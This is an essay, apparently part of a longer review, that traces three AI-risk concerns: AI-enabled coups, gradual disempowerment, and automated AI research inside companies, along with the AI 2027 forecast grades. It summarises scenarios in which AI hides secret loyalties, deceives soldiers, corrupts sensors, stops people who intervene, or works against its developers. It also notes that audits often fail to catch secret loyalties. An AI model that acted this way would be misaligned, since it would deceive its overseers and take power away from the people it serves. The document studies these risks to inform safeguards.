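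The paper identifies three risk factors, the most visible of which is AI that openly obeys the head of an institution. A president who is also commander-in-chief can reasonably ask for military robots that follow presidential orders, and Davidson thinks building them this way might be completely legal in the United States today. American soldiers, by contrast, are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues.

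AI could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve its users while working for somebody else, most likely a leader of the company that built it. So many engineers work on a new model today that tampering with it unnoticed would be very difficult, but that protection disappears if AI replaces the engineers. One generation of AI could then pass the loyalty to the next, until the loyalty reached systems that the company supplied to the army. Auditing those systems at the time of purchase might be too late, because the loyalty could have been introduced years earlier.

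The remaining factor is exclusive access to very capable AI. "AI-Enabled Coups" estimates that by 2030 a single project could run between one and ten billion copies of an AI as capable as a human expert, if it needed no more computation than a human brain. Davidson told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a company leader who diverted 1% of a project's computing power could have the equivalent of a million hard-working people looking for ways to seize power. No one plotting a coup has ever had that much help, and the AIs wouldn't include any potential whistleblowers.

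### Safeguards and who would keep them

Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and many of the recommendations are meant to preserve that check after automation. AI companies would write rules against helping with coups into their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties, and security would have to hold even against the company's own chief executive. Governments would buy military AI from several independent suppliers and make sure no one person commanded enough of it to take over. Another recommendation is not to merge AI development into a single national project unless other risks require it, since nobody outside would have the expertise to check its work.

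A rule that AI must obey the law is less helpful in a constitutional crisis, when the president, the legislature and the courts may disagree about what the law is. The authors consider having AI defer to a committee that interprets its rules, but then the committee could stage the coup. If the AI interprets the rules itself, someone may find a loophole. Their most confident advice is to test models on a huge number of strange cases beforehand. This seems sensible, but it leaves open what the right answer is in each case.

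A more basic difficulty is that the people best placed to seize power are often the ones who would have to adopt the safeguards. The authors reply that many potential coup leaders are probably opportunists. An executive who would never plan a coup from the start might still take an easy chance. Davidson therefore wants companies to introduce controls early, when they look like routine protection against spies and rogue employees and applying them to senior staff would seem natural. These controls would do little against someone determined, but they could reduce the number of people who get the chance.

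### What the eight stories add

The report is organized by risk factor, and its scenarios sit in boxes labeled "illustrative". Most are a paragraph long.

| Scenario | What it adds |
|---|---|
| A company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction | An ordinary decision about productivity creates the danger before anyone is planning a coup |
| An army buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state | Nobody has decided which comes first when the two conflict |
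| A president openly replaces government staff with loyal AI | Officials who resign in protest no longer bring the government to a halt |
| The head of a national AI project makes all later systems loyal to himself | The three risk factors build on each other in a particular order |
| A president uses secret cyber capabilities against his own army | The attacker is someone with authorized access |
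| A company builds drones to resist a government that wants to break it up | An attempt to limit the company's power sets off the coup |
| A head of state uses AI to win landslides, then dissolves the legislature | Little beyond familiar accounts of democratic decline |
| Officers tamper with an AI adviser that most of the army uses | One system can change what every soldier believes about the others |

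The story about the army's adviser is probably the most useful. Plotters have traditionally seized radio stations to announce that they have won. In this story, soldiers who doubt the announcement ask the AI adviser they trust, and it tells all of them at once that the coup has broad support. This connects Singh's account of coups to a specific purchasing decision, because it gives even an army with no autonomous weapons a reason not to rely on one adviser.

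The story about AI engineers also leads to one of the report's later recommendations. Giving a model a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so an AI that refuses only illegal instructions would comply if asked to do it. The report therefore recommends prohibiting secret loyalties separately.

The other boxes mostly make the surrounding analysis easier to picture, and they are too short to test it. In the national project story, the leader's AI starts designing military equipment, and within a sentence or so the army's drones, tanks and communication networks are all loyal to him. Davidson told AXRP that building in such loyalties could be a very hard technical problem, because a real army would use hundreds of specialized AI systems, contractors would review the designs, and the military already looks for foreign spies. He doesn't know whether a hidden loyalty could survive under those conditions.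 Someone writing the same events as a future history would have had to work out what happened in those years month by month.

Davidson learned of another gap while talking a plot through with Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP. Filan suggested that a plotter's full plan includes both making the AI secretly loyal and spreading it more widely than the company otherwise would. Davidson said he hadn't thought of this. He agreed that a plotter would probably want to get the AI into the army before competitors did, and that an executive who feared losing control of the AI would have a reason to hold back. The conversation took place four months after the report was published, and after dozens of people had commented on it.

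There's little sign that the eight stories produced the main ideas. When 80,000 Hours asked who else worked on the subject, Davidson said that Carl Shulman had been talking about it for a few years and that Finnveden should get credit for anything sensible in the interview.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The fear that machines will let the powerful do without soldiers is at least 11 years older than the report. Noah Smith (2014), in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, described a future in which robot armies protect the rich in fortified enclaves. His argument, which Asia Times' *The future of war is the future of society* (2025) later repeated, starts from the premise that people with guns are cheap and easy to train, so a large crowd of them can resist a government. *Drones are about to upheave society in a way we haven't seen*, Smith's version for the news site Quartz, concludes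 that ordinary people will lose this power once robots become more cost-effective than infantry.

Smith also made the comparison with rogue AI that Davidson would later make. Arnold Kling, in *If you are worried about inequality now*, quotes him as saying that we should fear the "Robot Lords" and not Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Kling thought it unlikely that the owners of drone armies would simply repress everyone else. Smith was worried about a ruling class and said less about how one person might take over a working democracy.

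Shulman discussed AI-enabled coups in Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)*, an 80,000 Hours interview published on July 5, 2024. He said democracies avoid coups partly because rival factions expect to do better by following the rules, and partly because the military would refuse to help anyone break them. AI could replace the people who would refuse. He wanted military AI to reject illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram it. Rival parties would audit the systems together, and changing the systems' rules would take something like a supermajority. He also suggested holding elections more often if technology started changing ten or a hundred times faster.

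Nine months later, the coups report made this its central argument and proposed several of the same remedies. Finnveden had also been working on related questions. Forethought's *Project Ideas*, which he wrote, warned in January 2024 that explosive growth could bring "rapid, destabilizing changes in power".

Secret loyalties have an older parallel in computer security. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how someone could tamper with a compiler, a program that turns human-readable code into something a computer can run. The compiler would then put a hidden weakness into other programs and into every new version of itself, while the code that people inspected looked clean. An AI that passes a hidden loyalty to its successors is similar. In 2005 David Wheeler proposed using a second, independent compiler to catch the tampering, and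 Davidson similarly hopes for two independently developed AI systems, so that one can audit the other.

Even the coup has a familiar fictional version. In *Revenge of the Sith* (2005), the head of the republic orders an army of manufactured soldiers to turn on its commanders and declares himself emperor.

*AI 2027* explores the same danger by following a small committee of company leaders and government officials who end up in charge of the most capable AI. Because it follows this one group over time, a reader can ask what each member could do without the others knowing. The coups report covers many more routes to power but gives each only a few sentences. The two projects weren't independent, since Davidson and his co-authors thank Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for comments, and ideas could have passed in either direction before publication.

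A third work from that April, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), also discusses coups, as one danger of internal deployment. It distinguishes deliberate coups from cases where a company gains political power without trying, because the government has come to depend on its AI.

### Was it neglected, and could it happen in a democracy?

Davidson called the risk "surprisingly neglected" in April 2025. Various people knew about it, but very few worked on it full-time. He thinks researchers who took superhuman AI seriously had expected AI itself to take over, which they considered both more likely and worse than a human dictator. Some may also have worried that discussing human power grabs would turn into accusations against particular people. Shulman's explanation was that the problem doesn't apply to current systems, because armies still need people to drive tanks and repair planes.

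One objection is that other researchers were already studying much the same thing. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites books from 2021 and 2022 on how surveillance and control of information help rulers suppress opposition. Davidson acknowledges this field but says it mostly doesn't focus on power grabs. He seems right to treat the two separately, because they call for different remedies. Limits on government surveillance would not stop a chief executive who had made military AI secretly loyal, but an audit of the model might. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also lists military power grabs separately from the concentration of wealth. The report's story about a head of state who wins landslides and then dissolves the legislature overlaps much more with the earlier research.

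Feasibility is harder to judge. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies. When pressed for a number, Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, and called the figure "very made up". He imagined a 40% chance that a leader decides to do something egregious and a 40% chance that the plan then works, which gives 16%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since either a company or the government could attempt it. The exercise is mainly useful for separating the question of whether a leader would try from whether the plan would work.

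It would take a president a long time to remove legal limits one by one, because changing the Constitution requires supermajorities in Congress and among the states, and senators serve six-year terms. Davidson admitted to 80,000 Hours that he found it hard to see how this route could lead quickly to complete control, even with brilliant AI advice. But rulers don't always use the official procedure. In Venezuela, the government set up a new legislature of doubtful legality and pressured the courts into accepting it. A president could also use early gains to push through careless automation of the army, which would make a military coup possible later.

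The word "coup" may draw attention to the less likely danger. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* observes that democracies now erode more often through elected leaders who expand their own powers than through classic coups. Davidson agrees about recent history, and the report covers both routes. But he argues that the pattern could change once soldiers are no longer human, so the rarity of past coups in rich democracies is only limited comfort.

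### What followed

The clearest follow-up concerns secret loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tests the threat from the coups report on models that researchers deliberately made disloyal. Auditors who could only question the models rarely caught them, but checks on the training data worked well. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, funded the work. The subject also had funding before the report, since Davidson and Finnveden did most of their research while employed at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker.

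Companies' rules for their models have moved in the same direction. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 includes a rule against helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. The familiar reasoning is that power grabs used to need the help of many people, and AI could remove that check. The coups report may have influenced this rule, but in 2024 Shulman had already named Anthropic's earlier constitution as a modest forerunner of the rules he wanted. The new constitution covers Anthropic's general-release models but not necessarily its specialized ones, which an army would be more likely to buy.

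Other writers have taken up the subject. *How to make the future better*, a list of priorities for improving the long-term future, begins with preventing autocracy after human-level AI and points readers to the work on coups. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, from November 2026, applies research on how governments prevent coups to the control of computing. Rulers often divide their forces so that no single commander can succeed in a coup. The paper argues that dividing control over computing works only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering.

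The coups report therefore sharpened existing concerns. Smith and Shulman had already described the danger, and Thompson had described a hidden flaw that copies itself into later versions. The report combined these ideas, identified the people most likely to attempt a coup, and matched each route to a coup with safeguards that researchers could start testing. Most of this came from asking what a coup requires and which of those requirements AI could remove. The stories about the army's adviser and the company's AI engineers sharpen the argument a little further, but most of the other stories, of eight in total, are closer to dramatization.

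## Tracing a concern: gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies without anyone plotting it and without any AI trying to take over. Companies, governments and individuals would keep choosing AI over people because it worked better or cost less. The paper is an argument, not a scenario, but three stories written between 2019 and 2021 had already described much of this process.

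### Why it matters that institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to whole societies. An economy or a government is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep it aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they can't run without human work and thought. Every society so far has needed people, so it is easy to overlook how much they gain from being needed.

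In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century. The economy is mostly people making things for other people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas worked to earn wages, and the customer pays for it with wages from their own job. If AI does the work, workers lose their wages, and businesses have less reason to make what those workers want.

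Companies that insist on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Employing a person also brings payroll taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI. The shift to AI can start before AI does the work well enough to replace people. A student who expects AI to take over translation may not spend years learning it, and the resulting shortage of translators gives publishers another reason to automate. In the paper's simple model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, several years of rising pay would not rule out a later collapse.

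Culture has depended on people too, because ideas needed people to hold them and pass them on. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful an ideology can become. If AI systems write and recommend most of what people read, and increasingly talk to each other, a belief could spread no matter how much it harmed people. A minor early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behavior in other companies' models.

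Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the paper attributes some of the growth of public education and political rights to this need. The need is weaker in countries that live on oil revenue. A government that taxes its citizens little has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the oil money to buy the army's loyalty. Profits from AI could put many more governments in that position. Automated security forces would also remove the people who might refuse an order, the danger examined in the work on coups.

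The paper's most useful point may be that a popular remedy for mass unemployment could make the political problem worse. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and voters get the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Nobody starves, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their profits on lobbying against the tax and persuading the public that it is backward.

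In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford food. The paper suggests taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and giving people AI delegates. But it says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Three earlier stories

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. Police can reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging reports, and an AI that optimizes the number will use whatever works. In the story, companies profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors' shares keep gaining value, but their advisers only make them think they are having an impact. People do get richer for a while, and countries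 that slow down fall behind, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

The second half of the story is more violent. Some AI systems seek influence, and they behave well as long as that helps them get it. Then a war or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover. Christiano also describes a quiet version in which military leaders issue an order and find it ignored. His main addition was the gap between what people want and what they can measure, though he noted that none of the concerns in the post were new.

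Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* followed in March 2021. In its scenario, companies buy software that automates their managers, and those that don't buy it fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities soon trade mainly with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers are being harmed. By the time people realize what is happening, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

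Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if the person in front wanders off. Retelling a story this way is a good way to separate the steps that matter from incidental details. The retellings are weaker as evidence that the outcome is hard to avoid, because Critch chose all the endings. A version in which regulators succeed would have shown which step had to change.

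The production web also had precursors. Critch credits Scott Alexander with the 2016 term "ascended economy", which describes a network of companies that runs without people and gradually comes to disregard their values. He also mentions Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac" (1955), in which automated factories keep producing after a war and the survivors can't switch them off.

A week later, Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written months earlier. In the story, factories, investments and weapons become too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by results. Early on, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the communications so that everything looks fine. Engineers respond sensibly by adding more sensors and penalizing AI systems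 for any deception discovered later.

After years of this, the systems have become extremely good at preventing anyone from reporting a problem. Human watchdogs can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. Eventually machines disable the sensors, replace the data with permanent good news, and kill or stop anyone who tries to intervene. The story shows how each reasonable repair can make the final failure harder to see. Christiano called it the latest in a long series of gradually improving stories, shaped by his own attempts and other people's. He thought that working through such stories might still change his views on alignment.

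The table compares the main steps of the 2025 argument with these stories.

| Step | Christiano, 2019 | Critch, 2021 | Christiano, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition punishes those who refuse to automate | Cautious countries fall behind | Cautious companies and countries fall behind | A country that stops alone becomes militarily irrelevant |
| People prosper while losing control | Wealth rises for a while | Goods become very cheap | People are healthier and happier |
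| Leaders keep their titles but lose their power | Investors and generals | Company boards | Chief executives, who rely on AI for talking points |
| Institutions stop serving people they no longer need | Absent | Companies no longer have to appease people | Absent |
| AI changes the culture | AI builds convincing political narratives | AI-run news sites, in a faster version of the story | Mostly absent |
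| Governments funded by AI have less reason to represent citizens | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Kulveit and colleagues therefore sharpened an existing concern. They turned one sentence of Critch's story into a general claim about why institutions serve people, and they added arguments about taxes and about how one institution's problems spread to the others. They support these additions with research in economics and political science, including studies of oil states. There's no sign that the additions came from a scenario. A scenario could have produced them if its author had asked what a finance ministry does in the year income tax revenue collapses, but none of the three stories follows a finance ministry.

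### Why the concern spread in 2025

Researchers had taken the slow version seriously for years. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports estimates that 75 AI safety and governance researchers gave in August 2020. They assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and estimated the chance that it had happened in each of several ways. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for all five named scenarios, including the first half of Christiano's 2019 story and a sudden takeover by a single AI. The slow version was neglected in 2020 even though many specialists thought it just as likely as the sudden takeover, which had received far more scrutiny.

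The main change in 2025 was that people wrote more about gradual disempowerment. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest conferences, included the argument in its proceedings as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). By August 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) had described gradual disempowerment as a class of scenarios with several groups of authors.

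The name "gradual disempowerment" probably helped. The 2020 survey had options called "War" and "Misuse", but it listed the slow scenario as "Part 1 of 'What failure looks like'". The term "robust agent-agnostic process" isn't much easier to use in conversation. Atoosa Kasirzadeh had published an analytic paper in January 2024 on "accumulative" AI risk, in which smaller harms build up until some event causes a collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* now discusses her work under the newer name. Her paper also shows that an academic format wasn't enough by itself.

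The authors' reputations explain less. "Gradual Disempowerment" had six authors, at institutions in several countries, but Christiano was already one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment, and dozens of forum posts link to his 2019 story. One of the six, David Krueger, had also written a long research agenda with Critch in 2020 that described mass unemployment as a slippery slope toward extinction.

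AI progress must have made readers more receptive. In 2019 they had to imagine AI advisers and companions, while the 2025 paper could cite people who called AI models close friends. But Kasirzadeh had nearly the same advantage a year earlier. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had been trying to make a version of the argument for a while "with little success". He headed the next part of his review "We Finally Have a Good Paper". That suggests sympathetic readers had been waiting for something to cite, though he is only one of them.

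An easy way to test whether AI progress was the main cause of the increased attention is to count how often people cited the older stories before and after January 2025. If it was, citations of the stories should have risen too. If they stayed flat while citations of the new paper grew, the name and format would be better explanations.

### Ownership, votes and aligned AI

The most detailed objections come from a skeptic's rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. The skeptic argues that people may lose their wages, but some of them will still own the companies, land and computers. If AI systems aren't paid, all income goes to these owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems are paid, competition between cheap copies might push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. The skeptic expects extreme inequality between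 people, but not a world in which everyone has lost power.

Kulveit replied under the post that owners can easily back the wrong assets during a technological revolution. His paper cites the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution strong and lost ground to entrepreneurs. Property also depends on a state that enforces it. That dependence matters more when people can't work, because someone who loses their savings but has a job can still eat. Another commenter noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. This is a good reason to expect most people to fall behind, but it supports the skeptic's prediction of inequality at least as well as it supports the paper's prediction.

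Votes and official positions raise a similar problem. The skeptic finds it hard to see how the presidents of the US and China, or the heads of the leading AI companies, would lose power if their AI systems told them the truth. Kulveit answers that formal power often stops being real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the monarch, who once had a great deal of say over it, now has almost none. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, and human leaders to approve whatever the AI proposes. If the AI served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and many people would resist.

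A commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power partly because they had seen what happened to those two. On this view, the example looks more like an ordinary AI takeover, in which a few countries fall by force and the rest surrender. The objection seems right about how kings lost power, but it doesn't affect Kulveit's narrower point that a title can outlast the power that went with it.

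Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks the danger remains even if AI does what its developers want and settles conflicts between their wishes reasonably well. The skeptic would worry much less in that case, and thinks it might be a grave mistake *not* to hand decisions to AI that is wiser and less selfish than people. The skeptic also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, since millions of AI researchers could work on the problem for years while society changed. Because the change is gradual, the skeptic argues, people could wait and respond once they understood it better. But as the 2019 story suggests, there may be no clear moment to respond to, and by the time people want to act, the institutions they would act through may no longer obey them.

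### The skeptic's own scenario

The skeptic complains, among other things, that the paper never describes concretely how a small group of powerful people would lose control, and so tried to write the missing story. In it, about 20 leading AI companies, in several rival blocs, sell systems that don't seek power but do waste resources on worthless goals of their own. Using these systems is profitable, and people adopt beliefs that justify it, such as that AI has a right to its preferences or that nobody should worry about what happens in 20 years. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling models that give unwelcome warnings.

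The skeptic then has to explain why leaders don't make a deal to stop this. In the story, the leaders believe it isn't really a loss and distrust each other too much to cooperate. To check whether another country's AI will keep a promise, one country's AI would have to inspect that AI's code and training data, which the other country won't allow. *AI 2040* had much the same problem with verification.

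A second attempt assumes that alignment has been solved. Companies could make truthful AI but don't, because it would make them look bad, and eventually even their own staff have no access to it. The skeptic found this "more convincing than I expected", but still thinks that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

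This is a small but well-documented case of a skeptic changing their mind by writing a story. The paper describes the pressures on leaders, and to write the story, the skeptic had to explain why leaders would give in to them. The explanation was that people come to believe whatever makes their profitable choices look good. Researchers could also look for this tendency now.

### Models and measurements

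Most attempts to model the claim are still conceptual. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* turns the economic part into a flowchart in which AI becomes capable, companies use it widely, and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford to live. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen after AI systems are in use, by controlling how society adopts them and making sure people's needs are met. A flowchart can help a government decide where to intervene, but it can't show that the steps will happen.

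*Why do we need social singularity?* notes that the gradual accounts all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to question, because mass unemployment could bring riots, a financial crisis or a government elected to shut down data centers. Any of these might slow AI development before people lost the power to slow it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose gathering real-world evidence by tracking the share of GDP that AI produces, separately from labor and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. Labor's share of income is easier to find, but a fall wouldn't show that AI was the cause, because higher profit margins or moving factories overseas can also lower it. We can also learn little from it about who makes the decisions.

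Oil states allow a more direct test of the political argument, and the results are mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests strong institutions can survive large revenues that don't come from taxing wages. But Norway still needed its people to work, so its example can't show what would happen under a government that didn't need them to.

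## Tracing a concern: automated AI research inside companies

*AI 2027* describes a danger that develops in months, mostly inside one company, whereas gradual disempowerment would take years and happen mostly in public. In the scenario, AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and the company keeps its strongest models to itself. Outsiders can't see how fast those models are improving, and a few people decide whether to continue.

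### What happens in the story

OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, wants to stay ahead of its American rivals and China, so it trains its models to be especially good at AI research. A model that triples the pace of research may be worth more to OpenBrain for its own research than as a product, so the company has a good reason not to sell it straight away.

| Date in the story | Inside OpenBrain | Outside |
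|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 is good at many things and great at AI research | Customers have an older model |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of research and might be able to escape and copy itself | A small circle of staff and officials knows, and so do Chinese spies |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human | OpenBrain doesn't release it |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 does most of the research | Customers get a smaller version, Agent-3-mini |
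| September 2027 | Agent-4 makes about a year's progress every week | The public doesn't know that it exists |
| October 2027 | Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them | A whistleblower tells the press |

A committee of ten company leaders and government officials then decides whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has an ending for each choice. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, it votes 8–2 to slow down, and OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with models its staff can understand. People survive, but power ends up with a small group of technology executives and officials. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that one could fairly call this "technofeudalism".

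### A small example of the multiplier

How fast the story moves depends on the research multiplier, which is how many times faster a company improves its methods with AI than without it. Suppose researchers on a ten-week project spend four weeks writing code, two deciding what to test and interpreting the results, and four waiting for experiments to run. If AI writes the code four times as fast, the project takes seven weeks, so the multiplier is 10/7, or about 1.4. Even if coding took no time, the project would take six weeks, and the multiplier would be about 1.7.

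To get much further, AI also has to choose better experiments, so that the company learns more from the same number of chips. The plot therefore needs more than a superhuman coder. A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects, who finds the scenario aggressive but plausible, explained that once superhuman coders exist, people working without AI might need about five years to build an AI that can do all AI research. With an average multiplier of ten, that takes six months, roughly the time between Agent-3 and Agent-4 in the story.

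The overall pace of AI progress rises by less than the multiplier, because some progress comes from using more computing power. If better methods and more computing power each contribute half, a multiplier of 1.4 makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

Real measurements are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that AI coding tools had more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

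### Sixty years of precedents

The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He wrote that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, so "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". He added that this was true only if the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it. His argument didn't depend on the involvement of companies, secrecy or committees.

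Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) added all of these. It opens with a story about a secret team inside a large company that builds Prometheus, an AI designed mainly to program other AI systems. The team lets Prometheus redesign itself repeatedly, hides it from the world and funds the project by selling what it makes. A few people then decide what to do with Prometheus. The book therefore contained the whole chain in *AI 2027* more than seven years before that scenario was published, although Tegmark's story has no forecast dates and moves far faster.

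Later versions of the idea were less like a heist story. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra described an imaginary company, Magma, that sets many copies of its model to work on research and loses control of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that automated researchers could fit a decade of progress into a year or less. He worried mainly about too little secrecy, because China could easily steal the companies' research. He wanted companies to lock it down and expected the government to take a leading role. Tighter security would also make it harder for outsiders to see what was happening inside the companies.

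METR warned about the internal use of AI models in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Companies had planned much of their safety testing around the release date, but someone could steal an unreleased model, an employee could misuse it, or it could cause harm by itself. METR recommended that companies test earlier and tell outsiders more about what they had built. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the research organization Apollo, came out two weeks after *AI 2027* and examined runaway automated research inside companies at length. The published scenario can't have influenced it much in that time, though Apollo's writers could have seen drafts.

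Kokotajlo probably wrote his argument against secret AGI development before *AI 2027*, which the team started in the summer of 2024. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which he published on April 18, 2025, argues that secrecy makes a company more likely to lose control of its AI and a few people more likely to gain too much power. He said it had been in his drafts for about a year. In October 2024, he and the policy writer Dean Ball wrote in TIME that companies should disclose the capabilities of models still in development.

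*AI 2027* sharpens this concern, most usefully by adding a calendar, which makes it easy to see that the same release delay can hide more and more research. If a company releases its models three months late, the public is three months of research behind when the multiplier on research speed is 1, but two and a half years behind, measured at the old pace, when the multiplier is 10. A regulator who only tracks how long companies wait before release would miss the growing gap.

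### Grading the story

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. For each prediction, the team compared actual progress with progress in the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the real gain was about a fifth of the predicted one. OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded the predicted $18 billion, reaching about $20 billion.

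The team then extended the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then the rest of AI research during 2027, starting about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, the start would come after about 32 months, in late 2027. The team expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so it adjusted its estimate to mid-2028.

The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the team averaged within each category before combining the categories. This gave between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team had a good reason for its choice, since it cares more about what AI can do than about how many chips a company owns, but the same people wrote the predictions, graded them and chose how to average them.

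The research speed-up matters most to the plot and was the hardest to grade. After publishing the scenario, the authors learned of a METR experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools, so they lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start. Suppose they originally thought the multiplier was 1.2 in early 2025, and now think it rose from 1.0 to 1.2 during the year. Measured against the original estimate, that rise counts as no progress. The AI Futures Project explained in a comment that this arguably made the grade too harsh. One author also had to explain to Second Thoughts, another newsletter, that the low score reflected how quickly the speed-up had grown, not how large it was.

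In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% and used 75% for their forecasts. Some of this increase came from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor coding score. Their biggest error was about how much public attention AI would get, which is weak evidence of how fast the technology is improving. In the August grading, they also estimated the speed-up from public and internal models separately for the first time, so the February score of 65% couldn't show whether companies' internal models were pulling ahead of their public ones.

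### A forecast that moved away and came back

The authors' forecasts have changed several times. The table gives their median dates and those of FutureSearch, the forecasting company that worked on the original timelines.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (for Kokotajlo, intelligence explosion) | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
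| January 2026 | Automated coder (superhuman coder for FutureSearch) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (superhuman coder for FutureSearch) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | 2031 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | No new forecast |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder, so the change in November was bigger than the dates suggest.

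FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside review of the whole story. FutureSearch found the scenario farfetched in 2025, but a year later thought many details looked uncomfortably close to reality. In the story, Agent-1 also becomes a good hacker by learning to code. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws, and the company's testers attributed this ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning.

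Other matches are looser. FutureSearch compares a passage in which OpenBrain sidelines "AI safety sympathizers" with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Both involve politics and AI safety, but OpenBrain removes some of its own employees, while the Pentagon punished a company. Anyone who looks for parallels in a 50-page story will find some. FutureSearch noticed that China, which has a major role in the story, had been largely absent from actual events. FutureSearch moved its own forecast by only a year.

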